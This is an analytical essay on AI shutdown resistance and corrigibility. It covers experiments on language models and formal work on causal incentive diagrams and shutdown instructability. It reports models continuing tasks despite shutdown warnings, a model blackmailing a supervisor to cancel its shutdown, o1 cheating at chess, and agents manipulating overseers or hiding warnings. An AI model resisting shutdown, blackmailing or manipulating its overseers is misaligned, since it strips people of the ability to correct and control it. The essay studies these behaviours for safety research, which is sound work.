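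It also fails for an agent that expects its overseers to catch its mistakes. *L* can then be negative, and the agent has a reason to keep oversight in place, much as the machine in the off-switch game has a reason to wait for the human. Clark's derivation uses no distribution over goals, so Gallow's objection to such distributions does not apply to it. But Clark concedes Gallow's point that the direction of an incentive, without its size, is not enough to predict what an agent will do.

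## The use of power-seeking theorems in studies of shutdown resistance

The power-seeking theorems show what most goals would favour, but not which goals a trained system has. Clark cites the theorems but leaves it as an open empirical question whether trained systems represent shutdown as undesirable. Since 2025, researchers have run relevant experiments on language models, and some papers now cite these alongside the theorems as two kinds of evidence for shutdown resistance. The experiments would support applying the theorems to these models only if the theorems give reason to expect the results and simpler explanations do not.

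### Shutdown in the middle of a task

The best-known experiment comes from Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI agents. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish 2026; preprint September 2025) reports more than 100,000 trials on thirteen large language models. As David Thorstad describes the design in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, each model worked through a list of maths problems, asking for them one at a time. Partway through, a message warned that the next request would trigger a shutdown. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of trials.

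The wording of the prompt made a large difference. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced resistance to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but Grok 4 still resisted in 72% of trials. Grok 4's rate was 67% when the instruction added that shutdown should go ahead even if it interfered with the task, and 2% when it gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction". The paper's abstract reports that some models interfered in up to 97% of trials despite an explicit instruction not to. The position of the instruction may explain this higher figure. Thorstad's figures are for instructions in the user's message, and Schlatter and colleagues found that models were less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, the standing directions that a developer gives a model.

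Palisade had published early results before the preprint, and Rajamanoharan and Nanda, two researchers at Google DeepMind, soon looked for a simpler explanation of them. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), they built a similar environment and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each of several conditions.

| Condition | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
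| Instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Instruction that shutdown takes precedence over everything else, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, with a warning that the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after the task is finished | 100% |

Rajamanoharan and Nanda also ran o3 and o4-mini 500 times in each of the last three conditions, and both models always complied. These percentages are not comparable with Palisade's, because Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted anything other than immediate compliance as a failure, including a brief look around before complying, while Palisade counted only successful interference.

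Whenever Gemini failed to comply after the plain instruction, its written reasoning included a statement that it had to find a way to complete the task or avoid losing its progress. In 89% of those cases, the reasoning also included the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. Rajamanoharan and Nanda concluded that the model was trying to follow conflicting instructions. They didn't rule out a mild preference for self-preservation, but thought this environment was too noisy to measure one.

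Palisade also tried clearer instructions and found that some resistance remained. Rajamanoharan and Nanda tested Palisade's wording in their own environment, where it worked less well than their own wording, so the two sets of results are compatible. The two groups also agree on the likely motive, since Palisade attributes the resistance to incomplete tasks in the title of its paper.

The results of Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch et al., 2025) are harder to explain in this way. As Thorstad describes it, Claude 4 could infer from fictional emails that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. In a further result, quoted in a comment on Rajamanoharan and Nanda's post, Lynch and colleagues removed the explicit goal and told the models that the replacement system shared their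 goals, but most still resorted to blackmail. Some wrote that self-preservation was critical, and others that nobody could verify the claim about the replacement. Lynch and colleagues suspected that the behavior came from a mixture of a desire for self-preservation, faulty reasoning about the company's interests and suspicion of the setup.

### Requests to stop during ordinary work

These experiments use a few invented situations, which a model may recognise as tests. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) instead start from recordings of agents at work. They cut a recording off partway through, insert a request to stop, and see whether the model stops, postpones, refuses or simply carries on with the task. The model can first check a digital signature to find out whether the request comes from its trusted operator.

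The tests used recordings of 50 tasks or sessions from each of three collections: SWE-bench Verified (software bugs to fix), Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) and SWE-chat (real developers' sessions with coding agents). Seven models each received six kinds of request at ten points in each recording, for a total of 63,000 tests. The models failed to comply most often on Terminal-Bench 2, in 3.6% of tests, compared with 1.4% for SWE-chat and 0.8% for SWE-bench Verified.

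They also ran a smaller set of tests without the signature check, and another in which they hid a false request to stop in a file or query result that the agent would read. In that last set, the agent should keep working. The table gives the results on Terminal-Bench.

| Model | Failed to comply, signature check available | Failed to comply, no signature check | Stopped at a false request |
|---|---|---|---|
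| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

A low rate of resistance is therefore not always a sign of good judgment. Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly always stopped when asked, but it also obeyed most of the false requests. Fable 5 ignored almost all the false requests, but when it had no way to check signatures, it also ignored almost a quarter of the genuine ones.

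A separate model sorted the agents' stated reasons for not stopping. On Terminal-Bench, 38.6% of the non-compliant responses described the request as suspicious and 22.0% put the task first. On SWE-bench, about half gave no reason, and 14.4% described the work as nearly finished. When a message warned Kimi that it had used 95% of its token budget, the amount of text it may process, and told it to stop at once, Kimi took the warning as a reason to hurry. Doubt about the sender can't explain every case, because 60.8% of the non-compliant responses on SWE-chat came after the check had confirmed the signature. Not all of these cases amount to resistance, since in 18.5% of the non-compliant SWE-chat responses the model agreed to stop and asked for no delay, but chose the action for postponing. Biyani and colleagues add that the stated reasons do not establish a model's underlying motivation.

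They used two other language models to estimate how likely each transcript was to come from a test. The estimates averaged 0.79 for the SWE-chat transcripts, 0.81 for a reference set of transcripts from real use, and 0.95 and 0.98 for the two benchmarks. The models evidently overestimated the likelihood of a test, but they rated the SWE-chat transcripts about as realistic as those from real use.

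### Where the theorems appear

Biyani and colleagues cite the theorems twice, in the introduction and in the discussion of related work. Both times, the papers by Turner and colleagues, Turner and Tadepalli, and Krakovna and Kramar appear in a list of eight theoretical works, with those by Omohundro, Bostrom, Soares and colleagues, Russell, and Thornley. In the discussion of related work, the list supports the claim that avoiding shutdown is useful for almost any goal. Biyani and colleagues use the theorems as motivation. They do not derive a prediction from any of them, and their design and analysis do not depend on them.

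*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training agents to accept shutdown that shares two authors with *ShutdownMod*, lists the same eight works in the same order. It says that the concern about shutdown resistance has long had support from theory and is now "beginning to see support from experiment". Repeating the list unchanged makes it look like standard background and hides differences between the works. For example, an experiment could support Omohundro's informal argument but have no bearing on a theorem about optimal policies.

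Rajamanoharan and Nanda do not mention the theorems, and the more general idea of instrumental convergence comes up only in the comments on their post. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) measures how readily language-model agents pursue instrumental behaviours. It lists the papers by Turner and colleagues and by Tarsney in its references, but this does not show that the study's design drew on them.

Schlatter and colleagues' abstract reports what the models did and derives no prediction from theory, but abstracts rarely cite anything, so this is weak evidence about the whole paper. Lynch and colleagues' subtitle presents their work as a study of insider threats, and *I must delete the evidence* (2026), a later study of agents that cover up crimes for a company, describes it the same way. Neither the abstract nor this framing shows whether the papers cite the theorems, so neither group should be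 counted as having overlooked them.

The clearest change is between two editions of an international expert review. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), published that January, gave the mathematical argument two paragraphs. It said that, according to some models, most ways a capable, goal-directed system could generalise from its training would lead it to undermine control. It warned that some key models rest on the false assumption that all these ways are equally likely, which is also Thorstad's main objection to Krakovna and Kramar. It added that AI systems' "goals" are neither well understood nor directly observable, and that experiments might help show whether the mathematical models are informative.

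A year later, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* left this argument out. Its section on loss of control mentions no mathematical results, and none of the 64 works first cited there presents a power-seeking theorem. The section relies instead on laboratory demonstrations and on accounts of how training can produce unintended goals. It does not explain the change or return to the earlier suggestion that experiments could test the mathematical models.

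### What the theorems would predict

In a passage that Thorstad quotes, Turner and colleagues predict that their idealised agents "would generally stop us from deactivating them, if physically possible". Turner's dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, cautions that learned policies are rarely optimal. To apply the prediction to a language model, we also have to decide where the model's goal comes from.

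If the model's only goal is the one given in the prompt, to solve the maths problems, then the argument that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead is enough to predict resistance. Counting how many possible goals would favour resistance adds nothing to that prediction. The coffee argument also implies that the model has no reason to resist once it has finished the problems.

If training has given the model lasting goals of its own, the theorems could apply, and shutdown would interfere with most of those goals as much after the maths problems as before. But when Rajamanoharan and Nanda moved the shutdown to the end of the task, all three models complied every time. This result fits a goal supplied by the prompt better than lasting goals that favour staying on. It doesn't rule out lasting goals, because a model might have them and still put instructions first, or might not believe that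 the threat was real.

The effect of wording supports the same conclusion. If Grok 4 had been pursuing a fixed goal that favoured staying on, a more emphatic sentence in the prompt should not have reduced its resistance from 67% to 2%. Turner and Tadepalli's version of the theorems arguably covers prompts, since it requires only a system with adjustable parameters, but its result counts over all the permutations of a parameter, and users do not choose prompts in anything like that way. *ShutdownMod*, with its 150 different tasks and sessions, comes closest to a count over the goals that users do give, and non-compliance there stayed below 4% in every collection. The models have presumably learned in training to obey requests of this kind, which the theorems do not account for.

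The large number of trials does not help to test the theorems either, because the theorems are about numbers of possible goals. Running one trained model thousands of times shows how that model behaves, but gives little evidence about what other goals the same training might have produced. For this purpose, the 100,000 trials by Schlatter and colleagues amount to at most thirteen cases, one per model, and these are not independent because some of the models come from the same company.

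The theorems do not predict how much models should differ. Turner and Tadepalli's conjecture about better training methods would fit the Palisade study, where the three models that resisted most were, according to Thorstad, the most capable of the thirteen. But capability alone does not explain the ranking of models in *ShutdownMod*. With the signature check available, Qwen 3.8 27B, a fairly small model, had the highest rate on Terminal-Bench, and Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol had the lowest. Without the check, Fable 5 had the third-highest rate.

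The coffee argument would lead us to expect agents to resist shutdown for reasons such as unfinished work. On SWE-bench, non-compliance rose from 0.3% near the start of the recordings to 1.2% near the end, where more responses also claimed that the task was nearly finished. The agents in the strongest 2021 theorems ignore any reward they collect along the way, so unfinished work would give them no reason to resist more near the end of a task.

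The theorems do not model doubt about who sent a shutdown request, because they treat shutdown as a state that the agent enters or avoids, regardless of who asks for it. An agent that wanted only to obey its operator would also ignore a forged request. On Terminal-Bench, Qwen's non-compliance fell from 21.6% near the start of the recordings to 2.9% near the end, mainly because fewer responses called the request suspicious. Some of the non-compliance recorded in the study is therefore a judgment about authority, which may be mistaken but does not require a wish to stay on.

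The blackmail result raises a different difficulty. An agent that wants a certain outcome has little instrumental reason to survive if its replacement has the same goal. It has more reason if it doubts that the replacement shares its goal, as some of the models' reasoning suggested. Otherwise, the behaviour would have to come from a desire to survive for its own sake, from bad reasoning, or from imitating how people act under threat. Both the coffee argument and the power-seeking theorems explain why agents would want to survive as a means to something else, so a model that valued survival for its own sake would not confirm either.

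In the comments on Rajamanoharan and Nanda's post, one of the authors distinguished "narrow" instrumental convergence, where a model resists shutdown because it would prevent the model from completing its current task, from a general tendency towards self-preservation produced by training. On this view, the Palisade results are evidence only of the narrow kind, which developers can manage with clear instructions. A critic replied that the distinction matters little, because a model that works out in each conversation that avoiding shutdown helps with its current task will behave much as if it had a lasting drive to survive.

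The critic is right that the logic is the same and that resistance does not require a stable goal. But the disagreement depends on whether instructions can reliably override this reasoning, which the theorems do not show. In these experiments, instructions usually could. The author conceded that such instructions might fail on a goal instilled by training, and the critic thought that blocking each unwanted behaviour with its own instruction would not work for long.

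In its funding appeal, *Help keep AI under human control*, Palisade Research explains that it expected reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning to pursue goals more relentlessly than earlier models. It tested this first with chess, where o1 tried to win by cheating, and then with shutdown, where the models resisted more than it had expected. It concludes that current training seems to produce models that "go hard" at tasks. This hypothesis is easier to test than the counting argument, because researchers can compare models from before and after a stage of training.

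### From resistance to catastrophe

According to Thorstad, some people draw a three-step argument from these experiments: some current systems resist shutdown in some situations, so without substantial intervention some future systems will too, and some will do so when their actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. Thorstad expects little dispute about the first two claims but gives four reasons for caution about the third, all directed at the study by Schlatter and colleagues.

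The strongest of the four objections is that the study did not involve a task in which the model would cause a catastrophe, or any serious harm. Nothing in a set of maths problems indicates that stopping matters much to anyone, so a model's continuing to solve them is poor evidence of how it would respond to an urgent, well-justified request to stop. The blackmail experiment partly addresses this objection, since the models in it did threaten harm, though to one fictional person.

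The study also used a single task, and Thorstad notes that philosophers of science warn against broad conclusions from single studies. *ShutdownMod* weakens this objection by finding some non-compliance across many tasks and several kinds of request. But all its tasks are in software engineering, and the low rates it found are also evidence against widespread resistance.

Thorstad's third reason is that most of the resistance that remained after models were told to allow shutdown came from one model, Grok 4, which researchers already considered unusually risky. The results for the other twelve models might even count as evidence against widespread resistance. This fairly describes behaviour after a clear instruction, but it leaves out the original condition, in which three models from two companies resisted almost every time. That condition matters because users will not always think to say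 that shutdown comes first.

Finally, Thorstad cites Rajamanoharan and Nanda's result at DeepMind that further clarification removed the resistance altogether. But they tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini, not Grok 4, the model singled out in the third reason. Thorstad also treats the message about being wiped and replaced as clarifying the request, whereas Rajamanoharan and Nanda added it to raise the stakes, expecting any survival drive to appear there. They also warned that their instructions might fail in a modified environment, or even in the same one with enough trials.

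The experimenters mostly make weaker claims than the argument requires. Rajamanoharan and Nanda think the Palisade environment shows that unclear instructions could lead to harm that neither the user nor the model intended. They think it offers little evidence that models pursue aims of their own. Palisade Research writes that current behavioural research mostly produces "existence proofs", which show that a model can behave in a certain way but not when or why it will. It wants researchers to study how training shapes a model's motives by examining the model's internal workings as well as its behaviour.

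Biyani and colleagues point out that their method tests only goals supplied in the prompt, and that models with misaligned goals from training might resist more. Krakovna and Kramar's theorem is about those goals from training, so *ShutdownMod* does not test it. Biyani and colleagues suggest running the same tests on models deliberately trained to be misaligned. They also note that they measured only what a model does after it is asked to stop. An agent that manipulated its operator into never asking would count as fully compliant.

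## Causal diagrams of incentives and the definition of shutdown built on them

An agent can avoid shutdown by ignoring the instruction or by preventing anyone from giving it. *ShutdownMod* can detect only disobedience. The power-seeking theorems treat shutdown as a state that the agent either enters or avoids, so they cannot be used to distinguish the two methods. Causal influence diagrams can, because they show each path by which a decision affects the agent's utility. Researchers at DeepMind and Oxford built a theory of incentives on these diagrams between 2019 and 2022, and in 2023 two of them, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt, used the same framework to define safe shutdown.

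### Diagrams and models

A causal influence diagram is a graph without loops that has three kinds of node. Decision nodes represent what the agent chooses, utility nodes represent what it tries to maximise, and the remaining nodes represent whatever else matters. An arrow means that one node directly affects another, and an arrow into a decision node means that the agent observes the other node's value before it chooses.

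Analysts had long used influence diagrams to help people make better decisions. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) used the diagrams to predict what a system trained on some objective would do. Its safety example is a recommender system that chooses posts for a user. The posts affect the user's opinions, and both affect the number of clicks, which is the system's utility.

The diagram shows what affects what, but not how or how much. A structural causal influence model adds this information. It gives every node except the decision a function that computes the node's value from a random term and the nodes with arrows into it. It also specifies a probability distribution for the random terms, which are independent of one another. The decision has no function until the agent adopts a policy.

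Once a policy is in place, we can use the model to work out what would have happened under different conditions. The notation do(X = x) means setting X to x by force, which cuts the arrows into X and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. This is different from learning that X equals x. In the first section's coin example, an agent builds an arm that presses its shutdown button whenever a coin lands tails. We can then infer that the coin landed heads if we learn that the button is unpressed, but not if we are holding the button up by force.

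### Intervention incentives and their repair

Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) gave the first version of the theory in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*. They define an agent as having an intervention incentive on a variable if it could expect more utility by choosing that variable's value itself. To test for this incentive on a diagram, they delete the arrows from observations that cannot improve the decision, then check whether a path of arrows leads from the variable to the utility.

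The 2019 definition covers what an agent would like to control, whether or not it can. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, gave the example of a chess program, which by this definition has an incentive to make its opponent resign at once, even if it has no move that could cause this. They concluded that the definition overstated the incentives that shape an agent's behaviour. The 2019 paper had noted that an agent can do nothing about a variable its decisions cannot affect, just as people can do nothing about the strength of gravity. But neither its definition nor its test required that the agent be able to affect the variable.

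The difference shows up in one of the 2019 paper's examples, a question-answering system that might steer events to make its answers come true. Stuart Armstrong had suggested choosing at random between a mode where people read the answer and the system gets no reward, and a mode where nobody reads the answer and the system is rewarded for accuracy. Under the 2019 test, the system still counts as having an incentive to influence the world in the second mode, even though an unread answer has no influence.

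Carey and colleagues repaired the definition by considering only the influence that the agent's actual decision can have. The 2021 paper by Everitt and colleagues refined it slightly and named it the instrumental control incentive. Write *D* for the decision, *d* for some alternative choice and U(X_d) for the utility if X behaved as though the agent had chosen *d*, while everything else responded to its real choice. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on X if, given what it observes, there is a *d* for which every optimal policy has

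E[U(X_d)] ≠ E[U].

For the recommender, this compares the clicks its posts actually get with the clicks the same posts would get from a user whose opinions had been shaped by other posts. If the numbers differ, influencing opinions is one of the ways the system gets clicks.

For a diagram with a single decision, the test is whether a path of arrows runs from the decision through X to a utility node:

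D → … → X → … → U.

If no directed path runs from the decision through X to the utility, there is no incentive, whatever the numbers in the model. Either the decision cannot affect X or X cannot affect the utility, so replacing X by X_d does not change the utility. If there is such a path, at least one model with that diagram has the incentive. The proof uses a model in which every variable is 0 or 1 and each node on the path copies the one before it. The utility then equals the decision, so the agent chooses 1, and making X behave as though the agent had chosen 0 would reduce the utility to 0.

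A path therefore shows only that an incentive is possible. On this test, the question-answering system has no incentive to influence the world in either mode, because both modes break the path, though in different places.

The 2021 paper kept the older notion under its traditional name, value of control. That notion is still useful because diagrams can leave things out. Everitt and colleagues noted in 2019 that the right sequence of moves in a Super Mario game can make the game run arbitrary code, so a variable that looks out of reach in a diagram may be within reach in practice. The newer test is more accurate only if the diagram includes every route the agent could use.

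The test also does not measure how strong an incentive is, and it does not cover side effects. An agent might change a variable in the same way under every optimal policy and still have no instrumental control incentive over it, because the change does not help the agent. Carey and colleagues also warned about proxies, because when two variables move together, an incentive to control one may produce the same behaviour as an incentive to control the other.

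### The test applied to a shutdown instruction

Consider an agent that decides whether to interfere with its off button. Its decision affects whether the human's instruction gets through, the instruction determines whether the agent shuts down, and shutdown affects the agent's utility. Interference also lowers the value of the task, so a second arrow goes straight from the decision to the utility:

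decision → instruction → shutdown → utility, and decision → utility.

A path runs through the instruction, so the agent can have an incentive to control it. The example in the first section shows that it does. Interference lowers the probability of a press from 0.5 to 0.1 and the value of the task from 10 units to 9, so the agent interferes and expects 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. If the agent still interfered but a press were as likely as if it had left the button alone, its expected utility would fall to 0.5 × 9 = 4.5. Because the two figures differ, the agent has an instrumental control incentive on the instruction.

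Utility indifference gives the agent a compensating term after a press. The agent leaves the button alone and expects 10 whether or not anybody presses it. It would still expect 10 if the press became as unlikely as interference would make it, so the incentive is gone.

The graphical test alone could not have shown this. The compensated agent's utility still depends on the instruction, which determines whether the normal or the shutdown utility applies, so the path remains in the diagram. The compensation makes the two sides of the definition equal by setting the numbers appropriately. Carey and Everitt therefore draw a second diagram for the objective that an indifferent agent pursues, replacing the real instruction with a value that the decision cannot affect. The test then rules out the incentive.

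This second diagram makes utility indifference look better than it is in one respect. In the coin example, the agent with the arm gets 10 for heads and, because of the compensation, 10 for tails. Suppose the instruction were instead what it would have been if the agent had not built the arm. The button would then stay unpressed after tails, the agent would get nothing for tails, and its expected utility would be 5. Since 5 differs from 10, this agent has an instrumental control incentive on the instruction. Carey and Everitt state without qualification that indifference methods remove this incentive. For utility indifference, that claim needs the condition that, once the agent has acted, the instruction is independent of everything else that affects the two utilities.

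An agent with no incentive to control a shutdown request may still ignore it. Suppose a chatbot earns reward for every minute of conversation and cannot influence whether its user asks it to stop. It has no incentive to control the request, but it also has no reason to comply. It may also have an incentive to control the shutdown itself, because a path in the diagram runs from its decision through shutdown to its reward. The 2021 paper calls the missing property a response incentive. An agent has a response incentive on a variable if every optimal policy responds to changes in that variable, and Everitt and colleagues note that this may be desirable for a shutdown button. The machine in the off-switch game has such an incentive because it can learn about its objective from the human's decision.

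### Path-specific objectives

Designers can use the 2021 test to identify an unwanted incentive, but they also need a way to remove it. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) addressed this problem for "delicate" states, which are parts of the world where the right reward is hard to specify and a motivated agent could easily do harm. A person's political beliefs might be an example. They trained the agent on an objective that gives it no reason to change a user's beliefs, rather than trying to specify which beliefs the user ought to have.

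The objective counts only those effects of an action that do not pass through the delicate state. To score an action, the designer works out the reward it would bring if the delicate state developed as it would have after some default action. The designer can estimate this development by simulating a trusted default policy, using a rule for how the state normally changes, or freezing the state at its current value.

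In their first experiment, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts, but a person is standing on the short path. The long path gives a reward of 1, and the short path gives 10, but only if the person is in the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and collects 10. The agent with the path-specific objective takes the long path, because its objective scores the short path as if the person were still standing there. This agent still takes the person's position into account, so it takes the short path if the person falls in for some other reason.

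The second experiment simulated a recommender system with ten types of user and ten types of article. The new objective slowed but did not stop the drift in users' preferences, without a meaningful loss of accuracy. The simulated users were designed to become more interested in whatever they saw, so even random recommendations caused some drift. Accurate recommendations caused more because they showed users the same topics repeatedly.

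Farquhar and colleagues concluded that removing an incentive makes an agent safe only if the delicate state is also stable, meaning that the agent is unlikely to do harm if it influences that state without an incentive to. They consider stability hard to prove and say that earlier methods of the same kind relied on it without acknowledging this. For problems longer than a single time step, designers also need a simulator or further assumptions, because experiments alone cannot identify the path-specific effects.

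A shutdown instruction fits this description of a delicate state fairly well. It is hard to say in advance how often people should give one, and an agent could easily do harm by preventing it. It is less clear whether the instruction is stable, because a chatbot could be so absorbing that its users never think of switching it off, even if the chatbot gains nothing from this.

### Two decisions with a human in between

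Carey and Everitt built their definition on a model in which the agent decides twice:

D₁ → H → D₂ → S → U.

The first decision, D₁, can influence the human's request H, where H = 0 is a request to shut down. The second, D₂, is the agent's response. S indicates whether the agent and any subagents have actually shut down, with S = 0 meaning they have, and U is the human's utility, not the agent's. The arrows may pass through other variables, and particular models can add more of them.

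Separating D₂ from S matters because an agent may try to shut down and fail, for example if its first decision created subagents that won't stop. The model also covers cases where a human pulls the plug, so that the request takes effect whatever the agent decides. It allows any set of actions and any human behaviour, whereas the off-switch game gave the machine three options and assumed a particular kind of human. The model of Soares and colleagues gave the agent two utility functions but did not represent the human's utility.

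Carey and Everitt consider only one request with two possible values. They argue that this case is likely the key to the general problem, because a system that has shut down is unlikely to resist further correction, and because each moment in a longer interaction can be treated as a separate shutdown problem.

Their running example is a very capable chatbot trained to maximise the time a person spends talking to it. Continuing the conversation benefits half of users (utility 1) and harms the other half (utility −1), while shutting down has a utility of 0 for everyone. Without manipulation, users ask the chatbot to stop exactly when the conversation is bad for them. Carey and Everitt model manipulation as reversing the request, so that only the users who benefit ask it to stop. The chatbot then obeys or disobeys. The paper discusses the first two policies in the table, and the other two follow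 from the same equations.

| Chatbot's policy | Users who benefit | Users it harms | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't manipulate, obey | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Manipulate, do the opposite of the request | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Manipulate, obey | 0 | −1 | −1/2 |
| Don't manipulate, always continue | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The third chatbot does everything it is told and causes the most harm, so obedience alone is not enough. We also cannot tell who is in control from the human's utility alone, because the first two chatbots produce identical results.

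### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Carey and Everitt call a policy shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions.

1. Obedience: if someone sets the request to "shut down", the agent shuts down with certainty, P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1.
2. Vigilance: with certainty, the human asks for shutdown whenever, on the information they have, continuing is worse for them than shutting down. They may also ask more often than this.
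3. Caution: shutting the agent down would not leave the human below a neutral level of utility on average, E[U(S = 0)] ≥ 0, where U(S = 0) is the utility that would result from shutdown.

Because the first condition uses do(), it also covers shutdown requests that never occur. An agent that arranges never to receive a request disobeys none, but it still fails the condition if it would have carried on after receiving one. Carey and Everitt use the term "weak shutdown instructability" for the version that covers only requests that actually occur.

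Without the caution requirement, an agent could obey a vigilant human perfectly and still do harm. Suppose the agent makes itself so indispensable that the human loses 5 units of utility if it stays on but 50 if it is turned off. A vigilant human will then not ask for shutdown.

Their main result is that a shutdown instructable policy is beneficial, meaning the human's expected utility is at least 0. The proof splits the situations in which the human may have to decide into two groups, based on what the human knows.

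1. In some situations, continuing is worse than shutting down. The human is vigilant and so asks for shutdown, and the agent is obedient and so shuts down. The human gets exactly the utility of shutdown.
2. In all the others, continuing is at least as good as shutting down, so the human gets at least the utility of shutdown whether or not they ask for it.
3. Averaging over both groups, the human's expected utility is at least what they would get if the agent always shut down: E[U] ≥ E[U(S = 0)].
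4. By caution, the right-hand side is at least 0.

For example, suppose the human sees a warning sign a quarter of the time. With the sign, continuing is worth −4 and shutting down −1. Without it, continuing is worth 3 and shutting down 1. Always shutting down is worth 0.25 × (−1) + 0.75 × 1 = 0.5 on average. A vigilant human who asks for shutdown only after a warning gets an average of 0.25 × (−1) + 0.75 × 3 = 2.

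With the same figures, if the agent hides the warning sign, continuing is worth 0.25 × (−4) + 0.75 × 3 = 1.25 on average, as far as the human can tell, which is better than 0.5. The human no longer needs to ask for shutdown to count as vigilant, so the agent still meets all three conditions, but the human gets 1.25 instead of 2. Carey and Everitt write that a cautious agent that ensures vigilance cannot avoid shutdown by deceiving people or withholding information. This claim is too strong, because their conditions exclude deception that makes continuing worse than shutdown on average, but not deception that only takes away some of the benefit.

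The proof of the central theorem takes the structural causal influence model and its notation for interventions directly from the 2021 paper. It also relies on the fact that the agent's second decision cannot affect the request or the information behind it. It does not refer to what the agent wants or use any of the earlier theory's results about incentives. The instrumental control incentive and the graphical test appear only when the shutdown paper turns to indifference methods.

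### Comparison with corrigibility

Carey and Everitt compare their definition with the four criteria of 2015. Obedience covers the criterion of assisting with shutdown. Because S stands for shutdown actually taking place, the agent must also make sure that the request takes effect and that its subagents stop, which covers the criteria about broken buttons and successors.

Shutdown instructability only partly rules out manipulation. A shutdown instructable agent might cure cancer while also manipulating people into giving it more computing power, because a vigilant human might not object to the combination. It might even manipulate people into being vigilant. Unlike the 2015 criteria, which concern what the agent attempts, shutdown instructability concerns the agent's behaviour and its consequences. This makes it easier to test, because nobody has to look inside the agent or assume that it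 maximises a utility function. But safety then depends on the particular human as well as the agent, so the same agent could be shutdown instructable with an attentive operator and not with a careless one.

An agent that understands people well enough might not need instructions. The chatbot that manipulates the user and then does the opposite of what they request shuts down in exactly the right cases, because it can infer from the reversed request what the user really wants. Carey and Everitt call such a policy shutdown aligned and prove that it is also beneficial if it is cautious. Every shutdown instructable policy is shutdown aligned.

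The reverse holds only under further conditions, at least in the weak form. The agent must be cautious, have reliable control over its own shutdown and not shut down indiscriminately. It must also be uncertain enough about the human's values that, whenever the human asks for shutdown or fails to be vigilant, shutdown might be the better option. This is close to the reasoning in the off-switch game, where uncertainty gives a machine a reason to defer to the human.

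An agent can have one of the two properties without the other when people change their minds. If the chatbot's user comes to care only about being obeyed, the chatbot that inverts requests gives the user a utility of −1, whereas shutting down would have given 0. In a 2020 forum post, Alexander Turner called an agent non-obstructive if people would do at least as well with it as without it even if their goals were different, and suggested that this was the underlying reason to want corrigible systems. A commenter, Dennis, suggested that corrigibility might be the only way to achieve non-obstruction.

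Carey and Everitt proved a version of this conjecture: a policy is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive under every change in the human's values and behaviour that leaves their vigilance intact. To prove that both conditions are necessary, they take any policy that sometimes disobeys or sometimes lets vigilance lapse, and construct a human for whom this failure is arbitrarily harmful. The paper's propositions don't use Turner's power-seeking theorems, but the question Carey and Everitt answered with this theorem came from his forum post.

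### Three earlier methods and a new one

Carey and Everitt then put earlier proposals into their model and asked what each would need in order to produce safe shutdown.

| Method | What they prove | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Utility indifference | Weak shutdown instructability | The agent's first decision leaves the human vigilant and shutdown possible; either instruction might come; shutdown never does harm on average |
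| Causal indifference | Full shutdown instructability | The agent's best policies leave the human vigilant and are cautious; at least one obedient policy exists |
| Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning | Shutdown alignment | The agent knows the human's values and what the human has observed; it controls its own shutdown; the human never asks for shutdown needlessly |

Both indifference results also need a large enough penalty for failing to shut down when asked. For utility indifference, the proof uses the older theorem that, before any button press, the agent acts as if no press will come. Such an agent doesn't prepare for shutdown, which is why the table needs the assumption that shutdown remains possible after whatever the agent does first. The construction software in the first section violates this assumption because the machines can no longer stop when the request arrives. In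 one place, the paper's listing of the algorithm appears to give the normal utility where it should give the shutdown utility.

Taylor's causal indifference replaces conditioning with intervention. The agent chooses the policy that maximises

E[R_N | do(H = 1)] + E[R_S | do(H = 0)],

where R_N is its normal utility and R_S its shutdown utility. It plans for both instructions, with fixed weights that it cannot change. Software that halts the machines on command scores 9.99 + 0 = 9.99, if a clean shutdown counts as 0, and software that does not halt them scores 10 − 1,000 = −990, so the agent writes the version that halts.

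The formula also removes the agent's incentive to build the arm in the coin example. When the button is forced to stay unpressed, the toss is worth 5 with or without the arm. Farquhar and colleagues treat Taylor's proposal as a forerunner of path-specific objectives, which extend it from mostly one-step decisions to longer interactions.

Neither kind of indifference ensures vigilance. That would take what Carey and Everitt call a bridging assumption, that an agent indifferent to which instruction it gets will also leave the human able to give the right one. They describe a case where this assumption fails. The agent earns a bonus for an act that also manipulates its overseer, who may then fail to ask for shutdown when it is needed. Both kinds of indifferent agent take the bonus and obey every request they receive, but sometimes no request comes, and the human ends up with a utility of −4.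 The agent does not manipulate the overseer in order to avoid shutdown, but it has no reason to refrain from doing so either. This is the problem that Farquhar and colleagues call instability, applied to a shutdown instruction.

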